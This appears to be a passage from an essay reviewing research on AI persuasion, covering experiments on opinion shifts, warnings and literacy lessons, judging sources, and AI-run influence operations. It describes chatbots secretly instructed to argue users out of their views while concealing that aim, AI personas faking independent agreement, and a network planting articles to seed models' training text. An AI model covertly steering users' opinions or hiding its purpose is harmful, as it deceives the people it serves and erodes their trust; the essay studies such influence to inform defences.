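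AI can shift opinions by voice. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British participants either talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, or recorded their own views on the question. Talking to a model told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough moved people almost 1 point that way on a scale from 0 to 10. A model told to hold the opposite view moved them about 0.4 points in the other direction. Neither model had been told to persuade anyone. A model with no assigned position also moved people 0.4 points towards "not far enough", perhaps because of leanings it had acquired in training.

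The researchers also coded each conversation for flattering and accommodating behaviour. When the model behaved this way, people enjoyed the conversation more and rated the AI as more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift any more. So how persuasive people find a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it has changed their minds.

People often return to the same chatbot for months, which might strengthen its influence or make them warier. *Talk2AI* (2026) collected four rounds of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults to let researchers study such changes. The best test so far resembled everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's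 view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

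One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Basic income appeared in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Among people who heard the arguments because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. The secret arguments were also short, which made them less persuasive, as with the restricted AI. They typically ran to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly.

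Users were also slightly more likely than the comparison group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would presumably lose more users. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through a political argument.

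In two experiments with 10,417 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found language models about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to either, but voters were much easier to reach with an advertisement than with a chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models against advertisements and found AI to be a stronger alternative. However, a more persuasive model increases the effect of each conversation without making people more likely to start one.

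The field experiment is strong evidence about a chatbot that has to introduce a subject its users didn't raise, but it doesn't settle what happens when users raise the subject themselves. Users asked whom to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, so a chatbot's maker would have few such chances to sway an election. People ask about money and work much more often, and those subjects made up 4.5% of conversations on the experimental platform. As in the earlier mortgage example, a user who raises such a subject herself may act on the answer before its effect fades.

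## Warnings and critical-thinking lessons put to the test

The woman in the opening example could have asked who stood to gain if she changed her mind. Such questions are prompted by what Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, call persuasion knowledge, which is what people have learned about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. A buyer who has met a few used-car salesmen can guess why the next one keeps mentioning another customer who is coming at four, and she takes her time. She may also recognise a fair tactic, such as a long test drive, and think better of the seller for it.

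*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) credits the idea with inspiring much work in consumer psychology, advertising and other fields. Researchers had hardly tested it against chatbots before 2026.

### Warnings about human persuaders

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined experiments in which people were warned that someone was about to argue against their views. Warned participants generally resisted the argument more after hearing it. If the topic affected them directly, they began to resist before hearing the argument, by thinking of support for their own position. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies, which Wood and Quinn cite, found an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance. If half the participants were warned, that is a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

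On topics that mattered less to them, people moved towards the persuader's view before hearing him speak. Wood and Quinn explain this as a way to avoid looking gullible, since a person who already half agrees can't be talked round. People tended to return to their original view if the researchers cancelled the talk, and if it went ahead, their early agreement made little difference to how persuasive it was.

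A warning could make people harder to persuade without making them any better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A person who responds to it by bolstering her own opinion and looking for objections to the other one can do so just as well when she is wrong. Some of the resistance may not involve thinking about the subject at all. It may be what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to reject a message simply because someone is trying to push you.

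### Telling people what a chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from late July 2026 in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which Hackenburg's team had found AI especially persuasive. They used that team's most effective instructions, which had the chatbot rely on facts and evidence without disclosing its aim.

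Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers varied the labels people saw. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot, followed by a banner that stayed up throughout the chat. A third group saw the badge and read that "this chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Their card gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its purpose.

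Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who knew the chatbot's purpose and instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat an effect of the AI label within 3.7 points in either direction as making no practical difference, and the label's effect was well within that range.

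People hadn't overlooked the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. It just gave them no news. About 98% of the people who saw no label also realised that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label. (The EU has required companies to tell users this since August 2026, a duty that "Protection that does not depend on the individual" takes up.)

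Those who knew the chatbot's purpose reported looking for flaws in its arguments and thinking of contrary information more than the others did. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they weren't detectably angrier. They also kept talking slightly longer than people who saw no label. In the transcripts, 15.5% of them openly disagreed at least once, using phrases such as "I doubt" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who saw no label. They thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it.

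This is how persuasion knowledge should work. The effect, a quarter of a standard deviation, was also similar to the average in the older experiments with human persuaders, though somewhat smaller. But people reported how critical they had been only after giving their final opinion of the policy, so the experiment doesn't prove that arguing back caused the resistance. Someone who had simply refused to change her mind might later say she had looked for flaws.

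The card also disclosed several things at once. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim may have put people off more than learning the aim itself, and the design can't separate the two effects.

### A warning that names no culprit

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a vaguer warning. Before the conversation, people read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. They weren't told that the chatbot they were about to use did any of this.

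The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which side it would take. Across both experiments, warnings reduced belief change by 48.1%, with an uncertainty range of about 37% to 60%. The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%.

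In points, the reductions were modest. The general warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and by 3.2 points in the other, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding the chatbot's side to the warning increased the 3.2-point reduction to 3.5 points. That is no detectable difference, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a useful one.

Taken with the British results, this suggests that what protects people is suspecting that a speaker is trying to persuade them. A label that identifies the speaker as an AI doesn't raise that suspicion, but a reminder that AI systems sometimes try to persuade people does, even if it leaves open whether this one is doing so. This supports the sameness claim. Someone who has learned only from dealing with people to ask what a salesman wants can protect herself against a chatbot with the same question,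 provided it occurs to her that the chatbot might be selling something.

### Half of what?

Both pairs of researchers measured how far each person's answer moved from before the conversation to after it. The figures in "AI against skilled human persuaders" mostly compare people who met a persuader with people who didn't, which removes any change that would have happened anyway. Comparing the 6.3 points with the 4.7 points that ordinary online workers achieved there therefore doesn't show that a warned listener moves further for a chatbot than an unwarned one does for a person. In the British experiment, even the people who saw no label talked to the persuasive chatbot, so there was no group to show how answers would have changed without it.

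The American experiments could also make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was, because it argued against each person's starting view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. Suppose a woman who would usually put herself at 80 hurriedly answers 90. If she ignores the chatbot's arguments and gives her usual answer of 80 the second time, she will appear to have moved 10 points in its direction.

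This drift affects people with and without a warning alike, so the difference between the groups is sound, but the percentage is less certain. If 2 of the 12.6 points in the British experiment would have appeared without any persuasion, the chatbot's real effect was 10.6 points. The disclosure removed 6.3 of those, or 59%, so "half" would understate the protection. "Half" could also overstate it, because the warning may have changed some people's answers more than their opinions. People who know that a chatbot is meant to change their minds may not want to admit that it has, because, like Wood and Quinn's participants, they don't want to look gullible.

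Suppose a warning does halve the effect of an AI conversation. AI's average effect in the debating experiments would fall from 12.9 points to about 6.5, slightly less than the 7.3 points that humans achieved without a warning. Per conversation, that comes close to the standard for "enough" proposed at the start, that AI should do no more damage than human persuaders already do. But if the same warning also halved the humans' effect, to about 3.7 points, AI's lead would be proportionally as large as before. Neither pair of researchers included a human persuader, so we don't know how a warning affects that lead.

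### When nothing raises suspicion

Participants read the warning minutes before the conversation it was about. Customers in a car showroom are similarly prepared, because they know that the salesperson walking over wants to sell them a car. A chatbot that starts to promote a product after months of impartial help gives no such cue, and the secret arguments in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues aroused little suspicion.

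An operator who wants to manipulate people won't volunteer a card that explains how. He could also display a false one, and a notice that the chatbot has no agenda might leave users worse off than no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the related argument that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A model that acquired its leanings by accident in training has no instructions to disclose.

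Orchinik and Rand's result offers a way round some of this, because a user can give herself a general warning without anybody's cooperation. She would have to remember it in her two-hundredth conversation as well as her first, however, and a warning that people see every day may fade into the background, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. (Warnings about flattery raise a separate difficulty, which comes up in "Influence that does not arrive as an argument".)

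### Teaching people to reason

A lesson's effects might last longer than a warning's. Teachers usually break critical thinking into skills students can practise, such as picking out an argument's premises and conclusion. People can learn these skills, up to a point. In 2015, the education researcher Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results from studies that used standardised tests of critical thinking. Teaching raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

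A standardised test sets problems that the students haven't practised, so the gain is some evidence that the skills carry over. But students taking a critical-thinking test know to look for bad arguments, and they may not do so in a friendly conversation about pensions. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites older psychological work which found that learning about biases in human thinking does not reliably stop people from falling into them.

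People also fail to use abilities they have. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which participants could consult a model that was usually wrong about the questions they were asked. They got 27% right without AI and 9% with it. Some who would have answered correctly on their own asked the AI and got the answer wrong, and a course in logic would do little for them. Paying people for accuracy raised the share they got right with AI only to 16%.

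*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether careful thinkers resist an AI's misleading arguments. Its 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the statement true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Half of this feedback was deceptive. Participants could then revise their rating.

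When an AI called a false headline true, people's belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones. Participants took a short test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check a tempting first answer. In earlier research, people who did well on such tests were better at spotting misinformation, but here a high score gave no significant protection against the AI. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe a false one when the AI explained why it was "true".

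Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they could be true even if the AI's verdict was false. For example, the AI might support a headline about a television channel's plans to expand by pointing out that the channel had hired a politician's former campaign manager. Encouragingly, invalid explanations were about a third of a point less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that lessons in logic could protect people. That is plausible, but they didn't test any lessons, and showed only that people already notice some bad reasoning.

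A persuader can also get around this defence by reasoning well. A logic lesson won't reveal that a valid argument has a false premise, or that six true findings about a tutoring scheme were picked from twenty. Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, an early model, and had to screen its explanations for quality. Current models presumably make fewer of the mistakes that the study's participants noticed, which would make logic lessons less useful.

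### Inoculation, and the difference between discernment and doubt

Inoculation tries to give people practice instead of rules. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that exposure to a weakened argument could prepare people for the full-strength version, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. According to Komissarov's account, people first realise that their view is open to attack, then rehearse a reply. Later meta-analysis suggested that the protection extends to arguments the lesson never mentioned.

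McGuire's method protects whatever a person already believes, even if it is false. More recent versions therefore teach the techniques of manipulation, such as scapegoating or offering a false choice between two extremes. In one large trial, 90-second videos reached about 5.4 million YouTube users, and viewers became better at recognising such techniques. In the game *Bad News*, players learn the techniques by producing misinformation. Komissarov proposes that students similarly encounter AI's flattery and confident mistakes under supervision, but he describes the idea as untested.

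People use emotional language and appeals to authority to support true claims as well as false ones, so recognising these techniques is not enough to tell whether a claim is false. Suppose someone rates true claims at 5 out of 7 for believability and false ones at 3. After a lesson, she rates them at 4 and 2. She believes false claims less, but she believes true claims less too. Her discernment would have improved only if the gap between the two ratings had widened, and it is still 2 points.

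Evidence is mixed on whether inoculation helps people tell true news from false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a reanalysis of inoculation games that found people became more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. They also cite a more recent meta-analysis that did find an improvement, and a trial in which inoculation helped only when people were also reminded to think about accuracy.

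Guo and colleagues then tried to teach people to tell true claims from false ones without making them more doubtful of claims in general. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. The resulting briefing described how common each group was and which groups tended to occur together. It also included a reminder that a claim isn't false merely because somebody uses a persuasion strategy to promote it.

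In their experiment, 749 American adults received either this full briefing, part of it, a simple accuracy reminder or nothing. Each then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by GPT-4o. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics and by almost nothing for familiar ones. True claims received an average rating of 5.08 or 5.09 in every group.

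The briefing didn't make people cynical, which is an achievement, but it didn't clearly make them more discerning overall. The result for unfamiliar claims is more hopeful, since those are the claims that people can't check against what they know. However, that result is imprecise (the margin of error ran from 0.03 to 0.80), and people rated their own familiarity with the claims after the briefing. Of the people who had to read about the strategies, 85% finished the study, compared with 92% of the others, and those who read about the strategies and finished may have been more motivated.

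The reminder may matter as much as the list of tricks. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the briefing without the reminder, the model became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. They found no sign of the same problem in people.

### Lessons about AI itself

A different approach is to teach people how AI works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which the player acts as a language model in training, first predicting the next word, then imitating model answers, and finally picking the answer that would earn the higher reward. In an experiment with 274 American adults, about half played the game and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting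 certain options.

The game reduced the odds of giving in by 42%, which would lower an even chance of giving in to about 37%. The margin of error on that reduction ran from 1% to 66%, so the true effect might be anything from trivial to very large. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so players probably did not resist merely because they trusted AI less. But the game also taught players about persuasion, by having them write persuasive messages about losing weight and showing them how models use emotional appeals. Much of the effect may therefore have come from learning about persuasion, and rather little from understanding how developers train a model.

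Most tests of AI literacy concern wrong answers, not persuasion, but they can still show whether lessons make people selective or merely distrustful. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. Some had first read a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. These students accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% for the others.

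Puppart and Aru tested only 36 students and could easily have missed a real benefit, so the title of their paper is stronger than the evidence supports. The increase in rejected correct suggestions is more worrying, though it comes from the same small sample. Taking longer over a decision did not solve the problem, because students who spent more time on the wrong suggestions rejected more of them, but the same was true of the correct suggestions.

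Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau saw a similar problem when they asked people to classify geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account from TRR 318, the German research centre that ran the project.

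Longer and more practical teaching may do better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and deciding when to ask again. Two days later, all 116 solved science problems with a chatbot's help. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

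Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor questions and the other pupils accepted 66.7%, but both groups accepted good questions about equally often. When a poor question had produced an unsatisfactory answer, the workshop group followed it up about twice as often. They were also better at judging which answers were correct. The workshop had used different subjects, so the pupils carried a habit over to new material, if only for two days. But the school's timetable determined who attended, and 27 pupils who had taken the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

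Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew the most about AI did so the most. A lesson that leaves people feeling immune to manipulation could make them less vigilant.

### Whether warned people also reject good arguments

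The warnings that halved belief change might have done so by blocking good arguments along with bad ones. Neither pair of researchers tested this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies in their study, including some favoured by the left and some by the right. The chatbot is unlikely to have argued for the worse side every time. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people who had played the game were less likely to give money to the chatbot that had no cause to offer, but they also seemed less likely to give to Save the Children.

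Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, and they take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. This suggests that the warning didn't make people distrust other chatbots, but it doesn't show that they kept listening to good arguments from the chatbot they were talking to. AI can also talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a warning might weaken that effect too. Orchinik and Rand leave the question to later research.

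Some discounting is right even when everything a persuader says is true. The mother in the tutoring example had good reason to lose confidence once she allowed for trials she hadn't seen. A listener who learns that a chatbot has been told to persuade her has a similar reason to give its facts less weight. But there is no reason to think the right discount is half, and it would vary with how much evidence the chatbot had to choose from.

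The quiz that Liu and colleagues ran would be a good way to test a warning, because its questions had right answers. Participants followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. If Claude was right half the time, they answered about 71% of the questions correctly. If a warning had made them 20 percentage points less likely to follow Claude in either case, they would have accepted far fewer falsehoods but still answered about 71% correctly. They would have lost as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

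Outside an experiment, a chatbot that hasn't been told to mislead people is usually right much more than half the time. If it were right nine times in ten and people followed it at the same rates, they would answer about 85% of the questions correctly without the warning and about 69% with it. Blanket suspicion helps only when a chatbot is wrong more often than it is right. A warning that applied only to chatbots with something to sell would avoid most of this loss of accuracy, but someone would have to know which chatbots those were.

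## Resisting authority and judging the source

People have to judge speakers as well as arguments to know which chatbots to distrust, but the advice to resist authority is ambiguous about whether they should. It can mean that nobody should believe something merely because of who says it, or that people should check whether a speaker deserves their trust. A patient who checks that her doctor is qualified and then takes the pills he prescribes follows the second piece of advice but not the first.

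### Why nobody can do without authority

Nobody can consistently refuse to take other people's word. People know when they were born and that Antarctica exists because somebody told them. Even tracing a chatbot's figures to their source means relying on testimony. If they came from the national statistics office, a listener can look up the office's tables, but she can't repeat its survey. McKenna describes an argument for lower taxes that cites data on growth. Unless the listener can evaluate the data herself, her view of the argument will depend largely on whether she trusts the person citing it. The argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it, but often she can estimate that merit only by judging the speaker.

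Philosophers disagree about what makes such trust reasonable. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily "blind", because she lacks the expert's reasons. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what they hear unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001) leaves that dispute open in *Experts* and asks what a layperson should do when two experts contradict each other on a matter she can't assess. A general entitlement to believe people doesn't help her, since she can't believe both.

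Goldman replies to Hardwig that a layperson may lack an expert's reasons and still have reasons to think they are good. What a listener learns about a speaker can change whether it is reasonable to believe him. For example, someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears a voice describing the passing traffic. He reasonably believes it until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

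### Which signs of a good source carry over to AI

Goldman suggests five things a layperson can use to judge competing experts: how they argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them (including those who awarded their degrees), what interests they have, and how often they have been right before. In everyday life, people also consider what a speaker would lose by being wrong and how much trouble he took to speak.

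Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence, although it is puzzling how a layperson could assess it if she can't answer the expert's questions herself. His solution is that some answers become obvious later. Only a specialist can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to repair an air conditioner can tell whether the repair worked.

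Judging a source by its track record also works well for AI, and in one respect it works better, because researchers can test a chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers. But the record is a good guide only while the chatbot stays the same. A company can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight, or give it new instructions, and a user who has had a year of good answers may not notice. Many of a persuader's claims also never become easy to check, such as a claim about how the economy would have done under a tax policy that the government rejected.

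Interests matter for AI too, though they belong to the company or campaign behind the chatbot. Interests can have a large effect even on trained experts. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

A chatbot also differs from most human persuaders in having no "skin in the game", as McKenna puts it. A human persuader either believes what he is saying or has to appear to, whereas a chatbot will argue for or against eating meat on request. McKenna compares this to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for whichever conclusion they liked. He doesn't think a lack of commitment is always bad, since people often lie because they have something to gain. A user who wants the best case on each side of a question may even do better with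 a chatbot than with two committed opponents, provided nobody has told the chatbot which side to favour.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard against AI than against human persuaders. A chatbot has no standing of its own to lose, and its maker's reputation depends on millions of answers, so misleading one user does that reputation very little harm. An anonymous operator who uses a model to run false accounts has no reputation at risk.

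People judge a source partly by the effort it took to write, and AI may weaken that sign more than any other. Suppose a councillor receives 200 letters against a housing scheme, each worded differently and each mentioning a particular street or school. A few years ago she could have concluded that about 200 people cared enough to spend an evening writing. Now one person with a language model could produce them all in a morning. The arguments may be as good as ever, but the letters are poor evidence of how many people hold them. This also hurts residents who did spend an evening writing, because they can't easily prove it.

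How well a speaker argues is also a less useful sign of expertise than it was. Goldman suggests that even a layperson who can't follow the evidence may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He warns that speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, because a well-coached witness has them too. A current chatbot can answer nearly any objection within seconds, whichever side it is on. If it defended a false claim against a human expert, a layperson using Goldman's test could easily side with the chatbot.

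### Ten witnesses or one operator

Agreement among people who found something out separately is powerful evidence. Suppose a woman gives even odds to a rumour that her local hospital is about to close its maternity ward. Ten accounts in a neighbourhood group then report that it is true, and each report is twice as likely if the rumour is true as if it is false. If they belong to ten people with separate sources, she should double the odds ten times:

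1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%

If one operator runs all ten accounts, she has heard a single report ten times. Even if he is as reliable as an ordinary witness, she should double the odds only once:

1 × 2 = 2 to 1, or 67%

If he would have posted the rumour whether it was true or not, she should stay at even odds.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second opinion adds anything. After the first speaker has made a claim, the likelihood ratio for the second speaker's agreement is

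P(second agrees | first makes the claim, and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first makes the claim, and it is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees with him whether his claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who repeats 80% of what the guru says, if he repeats true and false claims equally often. But a colleague who checks claims before repeating them, and so passes on 90% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones, doubles the odds that a claim is true when she repeats it, even though she got it from someone else.

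Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One kind of case seems to favour Coady. If a careful friend has chosen one economist to follow out of dozens, his choice is some evidence that she is worth following, even if he now repeats everything she says. The ten accounts' agreement provides no such evidence about their operator, because they didn't choose their operator.

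In practice the woman won't know who runs the accounts, but even a slight suspicion that one person runs them all should make a large difference to her confidence in what they tell her. Suppose she asks all ten whether the rumour is true, and all ten say yes. An independent witness would say yes two times in three if it were true and one time in three if it were false. A single operator is just as reliable, but all his accounts give the same answer. If she had been certain the accounts were independent, she should now be 99.9% confident in the rumour. If she had thought there was a 1% chance that one operator ran them all, she should be about 88% confident, and if she had thought there was a 10% chance, about 71%.

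Her suspicion counts for so much because ten independent witnesses would rarely all agree. Even if the rumour were true, all ten would say yes less than 2% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore a warning sign, but an operator who knows this can have two of his accounts express doubts.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could produce such false agreement on a large scale. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common aim in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. A single operator could run thousands of these accounts. Older networks of automated accounts could often be detected because they posted similar things at similar times, whereas these personas could each have their own slang,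 photographs and habits. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so a persona might succeed without offering any argument.

A second chatbot isn't necessarily an independent source either. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the network mainly targets the software that collects training text for language models. If two chatbots are trained on the planted articles, a user who asks both about a rumour may get two confirmations that come from the same source.

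### Invented people and borrowed experts

Operators have already begun to use AI personas. The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into campaigns in which AI agents opened false accounts and filled them with posts. In one case, the Israeli firm IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts, about 1,000 of which worked, and gave them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. IntelEye's co-founder denied running an influence campaign and described the project as defensive research. He also said the accounts had little success in increasing engagement.

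Other operators have invented people who seem to have nothing in common. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write posts against American data centres in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Before the US midterm elections, another New York Times investigation found hundreds of AI-generated "influencers" who looked like everyday supporters, according to Alethea, a company that contributed to it. A reader who sees a student in Atlanta and a designer in San Diego agree will naturally assume they reached their opinions separately.

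There is much less evidence that these campaigns change opinions. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran false Twitter accounts in 2016, but Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the material and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held back human-run operations. Later networks have done somewhat better at finding an audience. Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) describes more than 50 false profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. Some of their posts got tens of thousands of views, but few real users seem to have engaged with them. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that about 79,400 accounts followed an Iranian network whose operators posed as American activists and students.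 Meta called the engagement "meaningful but limited".

The number of false accounts has not risen sharply either. Two Six Technologies counted between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts on X for each of Russia and China throughout 2024–2026, and found that such accounts halved their output of posts. It saw little sign that operators were using AI agents to open new ones. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes campaigns that combine humans and AI as more likely than fully autonomous ones, because an effective operation still depends on local networks. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains an open question whether foreign campaigns of this kind influence public opinion.

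Someone who ignores anonymous accounts and looks for qualified experts can still encounter a forgery. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a website that presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. It claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the site.

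Accused of not being a legitimate think tank, the institute insisted that it was. But Fortune (2026) found that one of its listed authors hadn't known it was using her name, and that some of its listed experts had died before it was founded. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that some of the Council's own experts were listed without their agreement. A reader who checked these people's credentials would have found that they were real, but she needed to check whether the people had anything to do with the institute.

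AI played a fairly small part in this. Most of the deception consisted of copied articles and stolen names, which a human forger could have managed alone, and the posts reached few people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two similar operations. In one, the operators placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in roughly a dozen real publications, under the names of seven invented journalists. In the other, a fake research centre hired people in Latin America who apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians. A reader who examined their motives would have found nothing wrong, since they worked in good faith. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

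### Who supplies the arguments

Even an honest persuader could do harm by supplying too many of the arguments that everyone else relies on. McKenna calls the stock of arguments available to a society its "marketplace of arguments". No one person can think of every consideration on a question like immigration, so people depend on newspapers, universities, campaigns and each other for a fair sample of the arguments.

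McKenna sees two ways AI could make that sample less fair. It removes the limits that time and labour place on how many arguments a human can contribute, so whoever runs the models can crowd out everyone else. And only a few companies can build a leading model, because doing so takes enormous resources. Even a company that sincerely promoted what it took to be the truth would be deciding which arguments most people heard, and it might be wrong.

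States, churches and press owners have long dominated public argument, so an AI company that did so would be a new example of an old kind of power. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, mention the divine right of kings, the idea that God had given kings their power, which helped free them from the control of parliaments and popes. Schroeder and colleagues note that broadcasting turned much of the public into an audience for a few speakers, and that politicians often exploited this. These precedents support the claim that AI manipulation is not a distinct threat, but they give little reassurance that existing defences are enough, since ordinary people's defences often failed against those earlier powers. Societies also needed rival churches, competing newspapers and laws on who could own a television station.

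The comparison also leaves out how visible the older powers usually were. A churchgoer knew that the sermon came from the Church, and a newspaper reader could find out who owned the paper. Someone who meets the same argument in a chatbot's answer, a neighbour's post and a letter to the council may not realise that one model wrote all three. Hidden sponsorship isn't new, though. Burtell and Woodside cite reports that the Chinese government enlists people to post in its favour so that it looks more popular, and they expect automation to make this much cheaper.

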